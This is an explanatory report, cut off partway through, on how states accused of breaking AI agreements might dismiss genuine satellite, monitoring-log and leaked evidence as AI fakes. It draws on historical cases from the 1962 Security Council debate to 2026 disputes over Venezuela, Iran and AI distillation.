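# When states accused of breaking AI agreements call genuine evidence fake

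## AI agreements, compliance evidence and the liar's dividend

States that agree to limit artificial intelligence (AI) need a way to check whether the other parties are complying. Much of the evidence is digital, such as a satellite photograph of a data centre, a record from a power meter, or a message copied from an engineer's account. AI tools can now fabricate convincing versions of these cheaply, and governments and the public know it. A state caught breaking an agreement can therefore make a forgery claim, asserting that somebody fabricated or altered the evidence, even when it is genuine. The liar's dividend is the benefit that a guilty party gains because its audience knows that fabrication is possible.

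The term "liar's dividend" comes from *Deep Fakes*, a law review article by two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2019), who first posted a draft in July 2018.

### The liar's dividend and the forged accusation

Chesney and Citron used "deep fakes" for all highly realistic digital falsification of images, video and audio. The broader term "synthetic media" also covers documents that AI generates or alters. In most of the harms they surveyed, someone makes a fake and an audience believes it. The liar's dividend differs because it requires no fake. The person in a genuine recording denounces it as a deep fake, and an audience that has heard how good deep fakes are has a reason to hesitate. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows as efforts to teach the public about deep fakes succeed.

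They also described a riskier form of denial, in which the accused person produces altered footage that seems to contradict the accusation. It is riskier because an expert may expose the footage, whereas a bare claim of forgery gives the expert nothing new to examine. Some listeners already want to believe such a claim. People tend to accept information that fits their existing views, and knowing that deep fakes exist gives them a convenient excuse to reject the rest.

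When the article appeared, the threat was mostly still to come. It describes a New York Times reporter who needed 1,861 pictures of himself and 1,023 of the actor Chris Pratt to make a semi-realistic video of his own face on Pratt's body. Current tools can make a more realistic video from a single photograph.

The opposite danger is a forged accusation against an innocent state. *Deep Fakes* mentions the dispute between Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which may have been partly caused by a hack that planted invented quotations from Qatar's emir on a Qatari news site. A forger could support such a story with video supposedly leaked from an unnamed intelligence agency, or release the forgery during a summit, when public anger might stop a government from signing. Chesney and Citron expected the most capable intelligence services to weigh such material sensibly, but not every state has such a service,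 and the forger may be targeting the public anyway. Under an AI agreement, the forger might be a rival looking for a pretext to withdraw, or a third party that wants the agreement to collapse. The innocent state would then call the evidence fake, just as a guilty one would.

Forged evidence and false claims of forgery each make the other more effective. A claim of forgery is plausible only because some evidence really is forged, so every forgery that investigators expose gives the next guilty state a precedent to cite. Once audiences catch a government falsely claiming that evidence was forged, they stop believing that defence, which makes it easier for a forger to frame the same government later.

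Something close to this second process has happened in Iran. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) describes the aftermath of the American strikes that hit an elementary school in Minab on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. When Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated. Later checks showed that it was authentic. The Iranian state had for years dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, and now people disbelieved its genuine evidence. Fakes had also circulated during the strikes of June 2025, when AI-generated emergency alerts spread alongside official ones. Although the episode concerns war rather than arms control, and private accounts made the false claim of forgery, it shows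 that people can continue to doubt a government that has lied even when it presents genuine evidence.

Chesney and Citron repeat a warning from Harvard's Belfer Center that an adversary could steal genuine documents and release them together with forged ones. The genuine documents would make the forgeries more believable. Once someone exposed the forgeries, the accused state could cite them to dismiss the whole leak as fake.

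Simple remedies are unattractive. Warning everybody about fakes protects innocent states from forged accusations, but it also makes it easier for guilty states to dismiss genuine evidence. Treating every forgery claim as a lie makes this harder for guilty states, but leaves innocent ones exposed to forged accusations.

### What an AI agreement might limit

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues sort possible agreements into five types: transferring knowledge, transferring resources such as specialised chips, pooling resources for a common goal, preparing for emergencies, and regulating the development and deployment of AI. Accusations of cheating are likely to be sharpest over regulation, where a state gives up something it might otherwise do in secret.

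One common proposal is to limit the size of training runs, measured by the number of arithmetic operations that chips carry out to produce an AI model. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, a number of operations above which special requirements would apply to development. Limiting computation is attractive because it takes place on physical chips, which Harack and colleagues argue states can control more easily than data or algorithms. However, better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit becomes looser over time. Developers may also learn to split one training run among many data centres with little loss of efficiency, and monitors would then have to watch small sites as well as large ones.

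Without evidence of compliance, two states may both exceed an agreed limit even if both would prefer that neither did, because each fears being the only one to hold back. Harack and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would gain by cooperating but fail to do so. Reliable information about the other side's conduct can make possible a deal that neither would otherwise risk. As a historical example, Harack and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, which became feasible partly because of new ways of verifying missiles.

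The information must also convince people other than the state that collected it. A government that is privately certain of a breach can leave the agreement, but it will look like the violator if nobody else accepts its evidence. If it wants sanctions or a ruling from the treaty's institutions, it needs other governments to agree. Kerr writes in *Arms Control in Today's (Dis)Information Environment* that arms control depends on accurate, mutually shared information at every stage, from negotiation to checking compliance, and that agreements also need some acceptance among publics and political elites. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls for means of verification that are trusted, visible and confidential. These aims are in tension, because outsiders cannot check what a monitor keeps confidential.

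### What states have agreed by late 2026

As of early December 2026, no publicly known agreement between states limits the size of training runs or gives monitors access to data centres. No state has therefore yet had to respond to an accusation of breaking one.

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI, but their September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). Late on the last day, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported the same two steps, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the meeting. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026)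 said it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. By November, plans for the dialogue included sharing AI testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

After the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced something closer to a rule. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says both that humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. A small automated strike would break the first commitment but might not break the second. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military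 AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. While the rule remains this unclear, nobody could prove a breach, however good the evidence. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Other governments have been building international institutions or calling for them. Stan (2026) reports in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* that 29 countries signed a treaty in July creating an intergovernmental body in that city. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Some developers also want an international body. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* quotes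 OpenAI's leaders on the need for an organisation that could coordinate a slowdown.

Whether monitors could check a limit on training is partly a technical question. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that states can constrain frontier development in ways that can be verified and independently audited. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort. One of their schemes would install special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and add a jointly checked data centre, where the parties could run computations on sensitive material without exposing it.

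### Three kinds of compliance evidence

Compliance evidence is any material that bears on whether a state has kept an agreement. The state being observed is called the host, and the state or body observing it is called the monitor. Disputes about training runs are most likely to involve satellite images, monitoring logs and leaks, which differ in who makes them and how easy they are to fake.

Governments and commercial companies can photograph a site by satellite without the host's cooperation, and the companies sell their images to governments, researchers and newspapers. An analyst can see new buildings, electrical substations and cooling plant, and can estimate from them how much computing the site might support, but cannot see what the chips are doing. Harack and colleagues therefore expect imagery and other unilateral methods to reveal the broad shape of a rival's investment in chips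 and power, but little about particular computations. Image generators can now produce a plausible overhead view of a data centre that does not exist, or add a hall to a genuine picture of a real site. It is much harder to make the fake image agree with what every other satellite recorded over the same ground.

Monitoring logs come from inside the host's facilities, either from the chips or from sensors on the power supply, cooling or network. They exist only if the host has let somebody install the equipment, and they can show things a photograph can't, such as how hard the chips worked and for how long. Logs are also the easiest of the three kinds of evidence to invent, because they consist of numbers and times that a forger could have typed before generative AI existed. AI mainly helps to give them the irregularities of a real machine. Nobody can tell whether a log is genuine by looking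 at it, so trust in it depends on who could have written to it, which is why engineers want sensors to sign their readings cryptographically. The monitor may suspect the host of feeding false readings to the sensor, while the host may suspect the monitor of rewriting the file.

Leaks are documents, messages or recordings that leave an organisation without its permission. They come from insiders, hackers and intelligence services, often through a journalist. A leak may show what officials knew and intended, which overhead images and power readings cannot. But language models can write a memo in the style of a given ministry or laboratory, and voice-cloning tools can imitate an official from a short sample of speech. Genuine leaks also tend to be incomplete, because a source who fears arrest has good reason to remove names, dates and file data. Those details would help with authentication,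 which means showing that an item is what its presenter claims and comes from the claimed source.

Careful handling after collection does not close this gap. In *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a study of evidence before the International Criminal Court, Dashti (2026) points out that a good custody record shows only that a file has not changed since investigators obtained it. A wholly synthetic file, or a real recording in which a forger has replaced one voice, can have a coherent history from the day of its upload.

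### The audiences for a denial

A state that calls evidence fake may be speaking to several audiences at once, and it does not need to convince all of them.

The treaty body, meaning whatever institution the parties have set up to judge compliance, can make a formal finding. An accused state may benefit from claiming forgery before this body even if the claim fails. Dashti notes that in court, such an objection can delay proceedings and force the parties into costly disputes between experts. Delay may be all the state wants if it needs three more months to finish a training run.

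Allied and neutral governments decide whether an accusation has consequences. Many of them own no imaging satellites and employ few forensic specialists, so they have to choose whose word to take. Some will have commercial reasons to prefer not to know. A forgery claim gives such a government a respectable excuse to stay out of the dispute, even if it does not believe the claim. Public opinion in allied countries also matters. Kerr recalls that in the 1970s the Soviet Union used media outlets and front organisations to turn Europeans against the American "neutron bomb", a campaign that strained NATO and altered American decisions.

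Technical experts are harder to mislead than other audiences, who rely on their judgment, but the accused state can still exploit their caution. Honest experts who have only a published, compressed copy of an image will say that they cannot rule out manipulation, and a government can quote them out of context. The experts will also ask for the original data, which the accusing state may withhold to avoid revealing what its satellites or agents can do.

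The accused state's denials may most easily persuade its own public, particularly where the government controls the press. Chesney and Citron expected authoritarian leaders to benefit most when people generally lose confidence in evidence, because the most prominent opinions prevail once truth becomes a matter of opinion. Survey experiments have begun to measure how well such denials persuade ordinary citizens, though diplomats and inspectors may react differently.

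### An invented case: Corvia and Talland

Suppose that two imaginary states, Corvia and Talland, belong to a treaty that forbids any training run of more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations. Members must declare their data centres and their large training runs to a treaty body. Corvia has declared a site with 100,000 AI chips and says that the chips only serve finished models to users. Talland accuses Corvia of an undeclared training run above the limit and presents three items:

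- a satellite image, bought from a commercial company, in which a second hall with its own cooling plant stands beside the declared one;
- a monitoring log from a meter that the treaty body installed on the site's power supply, with a steady draw of about 350 megawatts for 120 days;
- a leaked internal message, sent to Talland's embassy by an unknown person, in which an engineer tells a colleague that both halls are working on one training run and that the next declaration will omit it.

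If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the declared chips would need 140 megawatts, and 350 megawatts would supply 250,000 chips. If each chip sustains 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second, 250,000 chips would carry out about 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 120 days, or roughly 10.4 million seconds. That is some 30 per cent above the limit. The declared hall alone would have reached about half the limit.

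Corvia replies that all three items are AI-generated and that Talland is looking for an excuse to leave the treaty. An outsider cannot dismiss the forgery claim out of hand, since existing tools could produce something like each item. But if Corvia is right, somebody has forged a company's photograph, a treaty body's meter readings and a private message, and made them agree with one another.

Corvia could also gain a good deal by discrediting only the message. Chips that serve users can draw as much power as chips that train a model, so only the message identifies the work as a single training run. Without it, Talland could still show that Corvia had broken the declaration rules by concealing a hall full of busy chips, but not that it had exceeded the limit.

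## How accused states dismiss genuine evidence

Corvia rejected the evidence outright, calling all three items AI-generated. It could instead have admitted that the photograph was real but said the second hall stored spare parts, or admitted to the computation but argued that the treaty did not cover it. Talland would need different evidence to rebut each answer, so anyone judging the dispute first has to work out exactly what Corvia is denying.

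### Six ways to dismiss evidence

An accused state can deny that a piece of evidence is authentic, attack its source, refuse to examine it, dispute what it shows, dispute the rule, or accuse the accuser. Corvia might do each as follows.

| Move | What Corvia might say | What Talland would need in reply |
|---|---|---|
| Denying authenticity | AI generated the photograph of the second hall. | The original image data and proof of where they came from |
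| Attacking the source | Talland has lied about its rivals before. | The same finding from somebody with a better record |
| Refusing to examine the item | Corvia will not dignify these files with a reply. | An open offer to examine them, made in front of witnesses |
| Disputing what it shows | The hall is real, but it stores spare parts. | More information about the hall, ideally from inspectors |
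| Disputing the rule | The limit applies to a single training run, and these were two. | The treaty text and a ruling on its meaning |
| Accusing the accuser | Talland broke the limit itself last year. | A separate inquiry into Talland |

Strictly speaking, a state claims forgery only when it denies that a piece of evidence is authentic, and experts can test that claim by examining the evidence. Iran made such a claim about documents describing its nuclear work, and Russia made one about videos of the missile launcher that investigators linked to the downing of flight MH17.

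Attacking the source can raise much of the same doubt as calling the evidence fake, with less risk to the accused state. If Corvia says only that Talland has lied before, listeners may conclude that the photograph is fake, although Corvia has not said so. If the satellite company later releases its original data and proves the image genuine, nobody can quote Corvia calling it fake.

Claims of staging resemble claims of forgery, but they dispute what the evidence shows rather than whether it was altered. When Russia said that the hospital scenes filmed after the chemical attack at Douma, in Syria, were a performance, it accepted that the footage was a real recording. Checking the file for manipulation cannot answer such a claim, because an unaltered recording could show either actors or victims. In the dispute over the INF Treaty, the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, Russia eventually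 acknowledged that the missile the United States complained about existed, but disputed how far it could fly.

Governments often choose words that leave their objection unclear. A spokesperson who calls an accusation "groundless" may mean that the evidence is forged, that it is too weak, or that the accuser has not produced any. The accuser can ask which item the state disputes and what it thinks is wrong with it. A state that believes it is the victim of a forgery has good reason to answer, since the details would help clear it.

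Some of these responses contradict each other. If the photograph of the second hall is fake, Corvia has no need to explain what the hall contains, and once it says the hall stores spare parts, it has in effect accepted the photograph. Such a change is informative but does not prove bad faith. Ministers sometimes speak before they know the facts, and a lawyer may properly argue both that a document is forged and that it would not show a breach even if it were genuine. The important difference is whether the state presents its second position as an alternative or simply stops mentioning the first. To tell which it did, an observer needs a dated list of who said what on the state's behalf.

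### The Security Council meeting of 25 October 1962

Soviet diplomats used nearly all of these moves in a single meeting during the Cuban missile crisis. On 14 October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in western Cuba. President Kennedy announced the discovery on 22 October, along with a naval "quarantine" to stop more weapons from reaching the island. The Soviet Union already had a public position to defend, because its news agency, TASS, had stated on 11 September that the arms going to Cuba were purely defensive and that the Soviet Union had no need to place nuclear missiles in any other country.

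*Security Council official records, 17th year* (UN Security Council, 1964) covers the meeting of 25 October, the Council's 1025th. Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative, held the Council's rotating presidency that month, so he chaired a debate about his own government's conduct. Adlai Stevenson, the American representative, spoke first and read out Kennedy's reply to U Thant, the acting UN secretary-general, who had appealed for negotiations.

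Zorin then argued that if Kennedy had really had proof of the missiles since 16 October, he would have mentioned it when he received the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, at the White House on 18 October. Zorin concluded that Kennedy had no proof, only false evidence from American intelligence. The argument sounded reasonable, but Kennedy had kept quiet because he and his advisers had not yet decided how to respond and did not want to warn Moscow. A monitor that delays an accusation while it plans its next step or protects a source lets the accused state make the same argument.

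In reply, Stevenson asked Zorin whether the Soviet Union was placing medium- and intermediate-range missiles in Cuba, and told him not to wait for the translation. Zorin said he was not in an American courtroom and would answer in due course. Stevenson said he was prepared to wait "until hell freezes over". Zorin tried to give the floor to the delegate of Chile, but Stevenson said he had not finished, and his staff set up enlarged photographs on easels in the chamber.

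Stevenson showed photographs of the same sites taken at different times. He began with a map and a photograph of countryside near San Cristóbal, south-west of Havana, as it had looked in late August. A photograph of the same ground from the week before the meeting showed some tents and vehicles and new spur roads. In another, taken a day later, he pointed out tents for 400 to 500 men, seven missile trailers and four machines for raising missiles into firing position. He then showed a different type of site, at Guanajay, with no military activity in August and heavy construction about six weeks later. Anyone who called these pictures forgeries had to suppose that the forger had invented a whole sequence of building work and fitted it to real terrain. Stevenson told the members that they could examine the photographs in detail in another chamber after the meeting, where one of his aides would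 explain them.

Zorin declined to look, citing an earlier photograph that Stevenson had shown at the United Nations. On 15 April 1961, two days before the Bay of Pigs landing, bombers had attacked Cuban airfields, and a bomber with Cuban air force markings had landed in Miami, where its pilot said he was a defector. Stevenson displayed a photograph of an aircraft with those markings as evidence that Castro's own airmen had carried out the raid. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had invented the story, painted the aircraft and recruited the pilot, and nobody had told Stevenson. Zorin said the Soviet delegation would not look at Stevenson's new photographs because nobody believes a man a second time once he has lied.

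This was a strong attack on the source because its premise was true. Only eighteen months earlier, the United States had used a photograph to deceive the United Nations about the same country, through the same ambassador. The 1961 photograph was an unaltered picture of a real bomber on a runway, but the bomber had been painted to look like one of Cuba's. An expert who checked the print for retouching would have found none. Reporters who looked closely at the bomber, however, noticed that it had a solid metal nose, while Cuba's own bombers had transparent ones.

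The 1961 episode was therefore a good reason to examine the new photographs closely, but Zorin used it to justify not examining them at all. This protected his position, since nobody could ask him to point out the signs of forgery. Stevenson responded by proposing a check that did not depend on the photographs. If Zorin doubted them, Stevenson said, the Soviet Union could ask Cuba to admit a United Nations team, and the Americans would direct it to the right places. Such an offer is risky if the evidence is forged, because inspectors would find empty fields.

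The same day, Zorin (1962) kept to the public line in a top-secret ciphered message to the foreign ministry in Moscow, *Telegram from the Soviet representative to the United Nations*. He described the photographs as "fabricated by American intelligence" and wrote that his delegation had "ridiculed the maneuver" of showing them. In his account, the pictures were meant to distract the Council from the real issue, which was American aggression and a violation of the UN Charter. He added that when Stevenson pressed him about nuclear weapons, he had referred to the TASS statement.

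The telegram suggests that Zorin may have believed what he said, since a diplomat has little need to persuade his own ministry. Moscow had kept many of its officials ignorant of the missiles. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, later wrote that his government had not told him about them. Or Zorin may have known and kept to the official version in a cable that other officials would read. Either way, a spokesperson's apparent sincerity is poor evidence about the facts. If Corvia hid a training run, its ambassador to the treaty body might not know about it.

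Zorin also reported on the Council's response to the photographs, claiming that Stevenson's efforts "met no support from other members of the Council". The United Arab Republic and Ghana proposed suspending the session so that the parties could negotiate with U Thant's help. Nobody objected, and the Council did not vote on any of the three draft resolutions before it. Zorin had an interest in describing the day as a success, but the Council did not in fact make a finding about the missiles. The Soviet Union could have vetoed one in any case.

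On 28 October Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, confirmed that the missiles existed by announcing that he had ordered them dismantled and returned to the Soviet Union. Fidel Castro refused to let United Nations inspectors into Cuba, so American aircraft photographed the sites as crews took them apart. Soviet crews also uncovered the missiles on their ships' decks for American ships and planes to check, and the Americans counted 42. Khrushchev still wrote of weapons that Kennedy called offensive, so the argument about the missiles' purpose continued. The forgery claim lapsed, though no one formally withdrew it.

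### Cases in which AI is the stated reason

Zorin blamed human forgers, but in several disputes since 2025, people have blamed AI. Only some of them spoke for governments, and some of the material they rejected was not genuine.

The clearest claim of fakery by a government minister came from Venezuela. On 2 September 2025 President Trump announced that American forces had struck a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people, whom he called members of the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua. He posted a low-resolution video of a boat exploding. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, responded that Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, had given Trump an AI video as proof. According to the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Ñáñez relied on Gemini, Google's AI model, quoting its answer that the video was "most likely" AI-generated, partly because the explosion looked like a "simplified,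 almost cartoonish animation". He also attacked the source in terms close to Zorin's. A news report archived by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, quotes him on the Americans' "history of imperialist falsehoods".

Journalists could check only part of this. Reuters ran the video through a manipulation-detection tool and found no evidence of tampering, but said that thorough verification was still under way, according to a report in the same Airwars archive. Finding no evidence of tampering doesn't prove that the footage is genuine. Daren Dhoray, a cybersecurity expert, told the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian that somebody could have passed a real video through an AI tool, which might cause a detector to classify it as AI-generated, and that outsiders did not have the original. When Trump released footage of another strike on 15 September, Reuters could not confirm whether it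 had been manipulated because the picture was blurred, according to a note distributed by Atlas News. The American government could have reduced the doubt by releasing better files.

There is stronger evidence for the strike than for the authenticity of the video. The Trinidad and Tobago Guardian reported that relatives and friends of Venezuelan men had identified them as victims. The Venezuelan government soon treated the strike as real. On 3 September the interior minister, Diosdado Cabello, condemned it on state television as an "illegal massacre", in footage carried by Atlas News. The following week he said that the Americans had "openly confessed to killing 11 people" and denied that any of the dead belonged to Tren de Aragua, according to Baird Maritime's *Venezuelan minister alleges*. Within days the government had gone from denying that the video was authentic to accusing the United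 States and disputing what the video showed. The American claim that the men were gang members remained unproven.

Venezuela had a particular reason to stop calling the video fake. It was evidence of American conduct, which Trump had published with pride, and a government cannot easily demand justice for a killing while claiming that the video of it is fake. A state caught breaking a treaty, by contrast, would be glad if everyone forgot the underlying event. The case still shows that calling evidence fake takes little preparation, since a minister simply put a question to a public chatbot and posted the answer.

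Iranian officials have dismissed evidence of events at home as AI-made. In early January 2026, during widespread protests, Ahmad Alamolhoda, the supreme leader's representative in Razavi Khorasan province, said that hostile media filmed crowds and then used AI to add anti-government chants. Iran International's *Khamenei's representative says protest videos and chants are AI-made* (2026) reports his remarks. The outlet is close to the opposition, but it also points to many independent videos in which protesters chant against the leadership. Alamolhoda's claim can be tested, because if it were true, recordings from bystanders' phones would lack the chants.

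Supporters of the Iranian government, not all of them Iranian, changed their position as evidence of the killing of protesters accumulated. Global Voices' *Iran's internet blackout as media event* (2026) describes how they first called videos fake, old or AI-generated and said that nobody could verify the victims' names. When the scale of the killing became undeniable, they accepted that people had been killed but blamed foreign agents and armed groups. Then in April, a pro-Israel commentator, Eyal Yakoby, posted an AI-generated picture of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as a record of the January killings. Alimardani and Rigot point out that once fact-checkers had exposed the picture, the Iranian government could cite it against all the genuine documentation.

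In the Minab case, private people made false claims to dismiss evidence from a government. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, posted the photograph of the graves on 3 March 2026. Opposition accounts in the diaspora called it AI-generated. A user in India claimed that a photograph of the same burial site came from Indonesia during the Covid pandemic, but Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, traced the image to Araghchi's post. Others said that video of the bombed school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, which DW, the German broadcaster, found to be false. The claim that a picture is old or from somewhere else is easier to refute than the claim that it is synthetic, because fact-checkers can check whether the supposed original exists.

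The doubters had some grounds for suspicion. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that a widely shared image of the burial was AI-generated and did not match the pictures Iranian state media had released. Someone who had seen that fake exposed might reasonably have hesitated over Araghchi's photograph. The Iranian news site IranWire raised a more careful objection. It accepted that the released images did not appear to be AI-generated, but observed that they showed far fewer than a hundred graves, while officials had announced a much higher death toll (Eikdar, 2026, *What Happened at the Bombed School in Minab?*). An honest sceptic can dispute what the photographs show in this way without claiming they were forged.

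The United States, which was accused of the strike, responded differently. On 7 March Trump said, "that was done by Iran", although video, satellite images and expert analysis pointed to the United States, as FactCheck.org reported in *Without Providing Evidence, Trump Pins School Bombing on Iran* (2026). In that answer he blamed the accuser but did not call the evidence fake. An initial internal inquiry by the American military then found that American forces were probably responsible, and by 17 June Trump was saying that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, according to Reuters' *Trump says 'nobody' attacked Iran girls' school 'on purpose'* (2026). The dispute had moved from who carried out the strike to what they intended, which the images could not show.

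French President Emmanuel Macron also spoke for a government, but the evidence does not show that he dismissed anything genuine. Protests over living costs on 17 October 2026 turned into rioting and looting, and Trump blamed Muslim migrants without substantiating the claim. Four days later, Macron complained of "AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France". ABC News' *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that he did not identify the images or explain how he knew they were false.

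Macron's general statement was true of at least one image. *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated* (Theodosiou, 2026) reports that detection tools identified a viral picture of two old people stripped to their underwear as synthetic. But much genuine footage of violence was circulating at the same time, and a listener could take his words to refer to any of it. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) proposes that officials who allege fakery should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. An innocent state could easily meet that standard, but one that wanted to cast doubt on a whole body of evidence would avoid it.

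### The dispute over distillation

The closest existing parallel to an accusation under an AI agreement is a public dispute between the United States and China over AI companies' use of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory on 8 September 2026 accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and alleged that these firms had since 2024 extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that language models process.

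The agencies also said that the companies sent requests through multiple pathways to gain unauthorised access, broke the American developers' terms of use, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. Chan (2026) notes in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that the advisory was more detailed than earlier American accusations. The accusation was still about companies and contracts, and no treaty forbids distillation.

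Two Chinese ministries responded within a day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, told the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress in AI to self-reliance. According to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026), she also said that she had not read the specific reports. This was a milder form of Zorin's refusal to look, and it likewise let her reject the whole accusation without having to say which parts were wrong.

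Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports the commerce ministry's fuller argument. A spokesperson called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use. This disputes the rule by treating distillation as permissible. The spokesperson then made accusations in return, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models and that Washington wanted a monopoly on computing power. The ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms.

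None of these officials called the American evidence fabricated. The closest claim came from the state-run press, where Chen and Li (2026) wrote in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory "provided no evidence". That is a different objection from calling evidence forged, which implies that there is something to examine. In July, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling an American model to build its Kimi K3, the independent researchers quoted by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* also pointed to a lack of evidence and did not allege forgery.

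There are two plausible reasons why nobody dismissed the evidence as an AI fake. First, the news reports of the advisory describe conclusions about methods and volumes but don't mention server logs that outsiders could inspect, so China had no particular item to call fake. Second, China had a better defence, because distillation is widespread and the rules about it are private contracts. A forgery claim would have weakened that defence by implying that distillation was shameful.

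An agreement that limited training runs would change both conditions. It would replace an argument about acceptable business practice with a numerical limit, so an accused state would find it harder to say that everyone does the same. The accuser would also have to show specific images and logs to a treaty body. A verifiable agreement is meant to make these changes, but they would also make a state that had broken it more tempted to call the evidence fake. If the American agencies had published logs from the developers' own servers, China could have replied that American companies fabricated them, with or without AI, and nobody outside those companies could have checked.

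### What AI changes

AI lets an accused state call evidence forged without saying who forged it, because anyone with a computer could have done it. In 1962 a forgery claim needed a culprit with the skill to alter a series of aerial photographs, and Zorin named American intelligence. He also needed a reason to think American intelligence would do this, which is why the aircraft photograph of 1961 was so useful to him. The more people and skills a forgery would have required, the less believable the claim became. Some officials still name a culprit today, probably because a familiar enemy makes the story more satisfying. Alamolhoda blamed Israeli and other hostile media, and Ñáñez blamed Rubio, but neither had to explain how the enemy was able to make the forgery.

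People with no power over the evidence can now deny it too. Alimardani and Rigot observe that preventing documentation used to be the most effective way to cast doubt on war crimes. This meant controlling networks, seizing footage and cutting connections, as the Ethiopian government did with its communications blackouts during the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. Only a state could do that, but private individuals can now spread similar doubt by posting a fake picture or by calling a genuine one fake. A government that wants to deny something can repeat what they have already said.

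Chatbots and image tools can also make a false claim of fakery look expert. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes how a self-described visual effects artist disputed the authenticity of photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran. The artist posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly marked signs of AI, along with answers from Gemini and ChatGPT. Two specialists found that the heatmaps did not resemble the output of real detectors, and one of them thought AI had produced the heatmaps themselves. A second photographer had recorded the same scene seconds later from another position.

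In another case they describe, the tool was real but the user misapplied it. On 9 March 2026 an account calling itself the Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute declared that a New York Times photograph of crowds in Tehran was fabricated. It relied on error level analysis, which looks for parts of an image that respond differently to compression. But it ran the test on a screenshot of an Instagram post, with the app's buttons and text still around the picture, so the result could not reveal anything about the original. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. Both accounts belonged to private users, but a ministry could commission a similar analysis, which would look more authoritative than a bare denial. Somebody would then have to explain the error to an audience unfamiliar with the technique.

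The possibility that AI fabricated one photograph does not explain a second photographer at the same scene, relatives who can name the dead, or missiles on the deck of a ship. It also does not resolve the contradiction when a government calls an event imaginary one day and a crime the next. The other five moves need no technology, and China used only those in the distillation dispute. If Corvia persuades its audience that AI drew the second hall, it still has to keep every other satellite from photographing the site, and it will eventually have to respond to a request to visit.

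## Whether calling evidence fake works

Corvia can benefit from calling the evidence forged even if nobody fully believes the claim. Some listeners may become less sure that Corvia cheated. Others may still believe the evidence but judge Corvia less harshly than if it had kept silent or confessed. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by asking ordinary citizens about politicians. Their results depend on the form of the evidence and on which other response they compare the denial to.

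### Scandals in text and on video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned about a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had made offensive remarks, largely about race, gender or identity. One was Todd Akin, whose comments both parties had condemned (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024, *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*). Participants then read a response that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician.

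Some responses tried to create uncertainty by saying that nobody can know what is true when there is so much misinformation. Others tried to rally supporters by saying that the politician's opponents would say anything to cause harm. A comparison group saw no response. Everyone then rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

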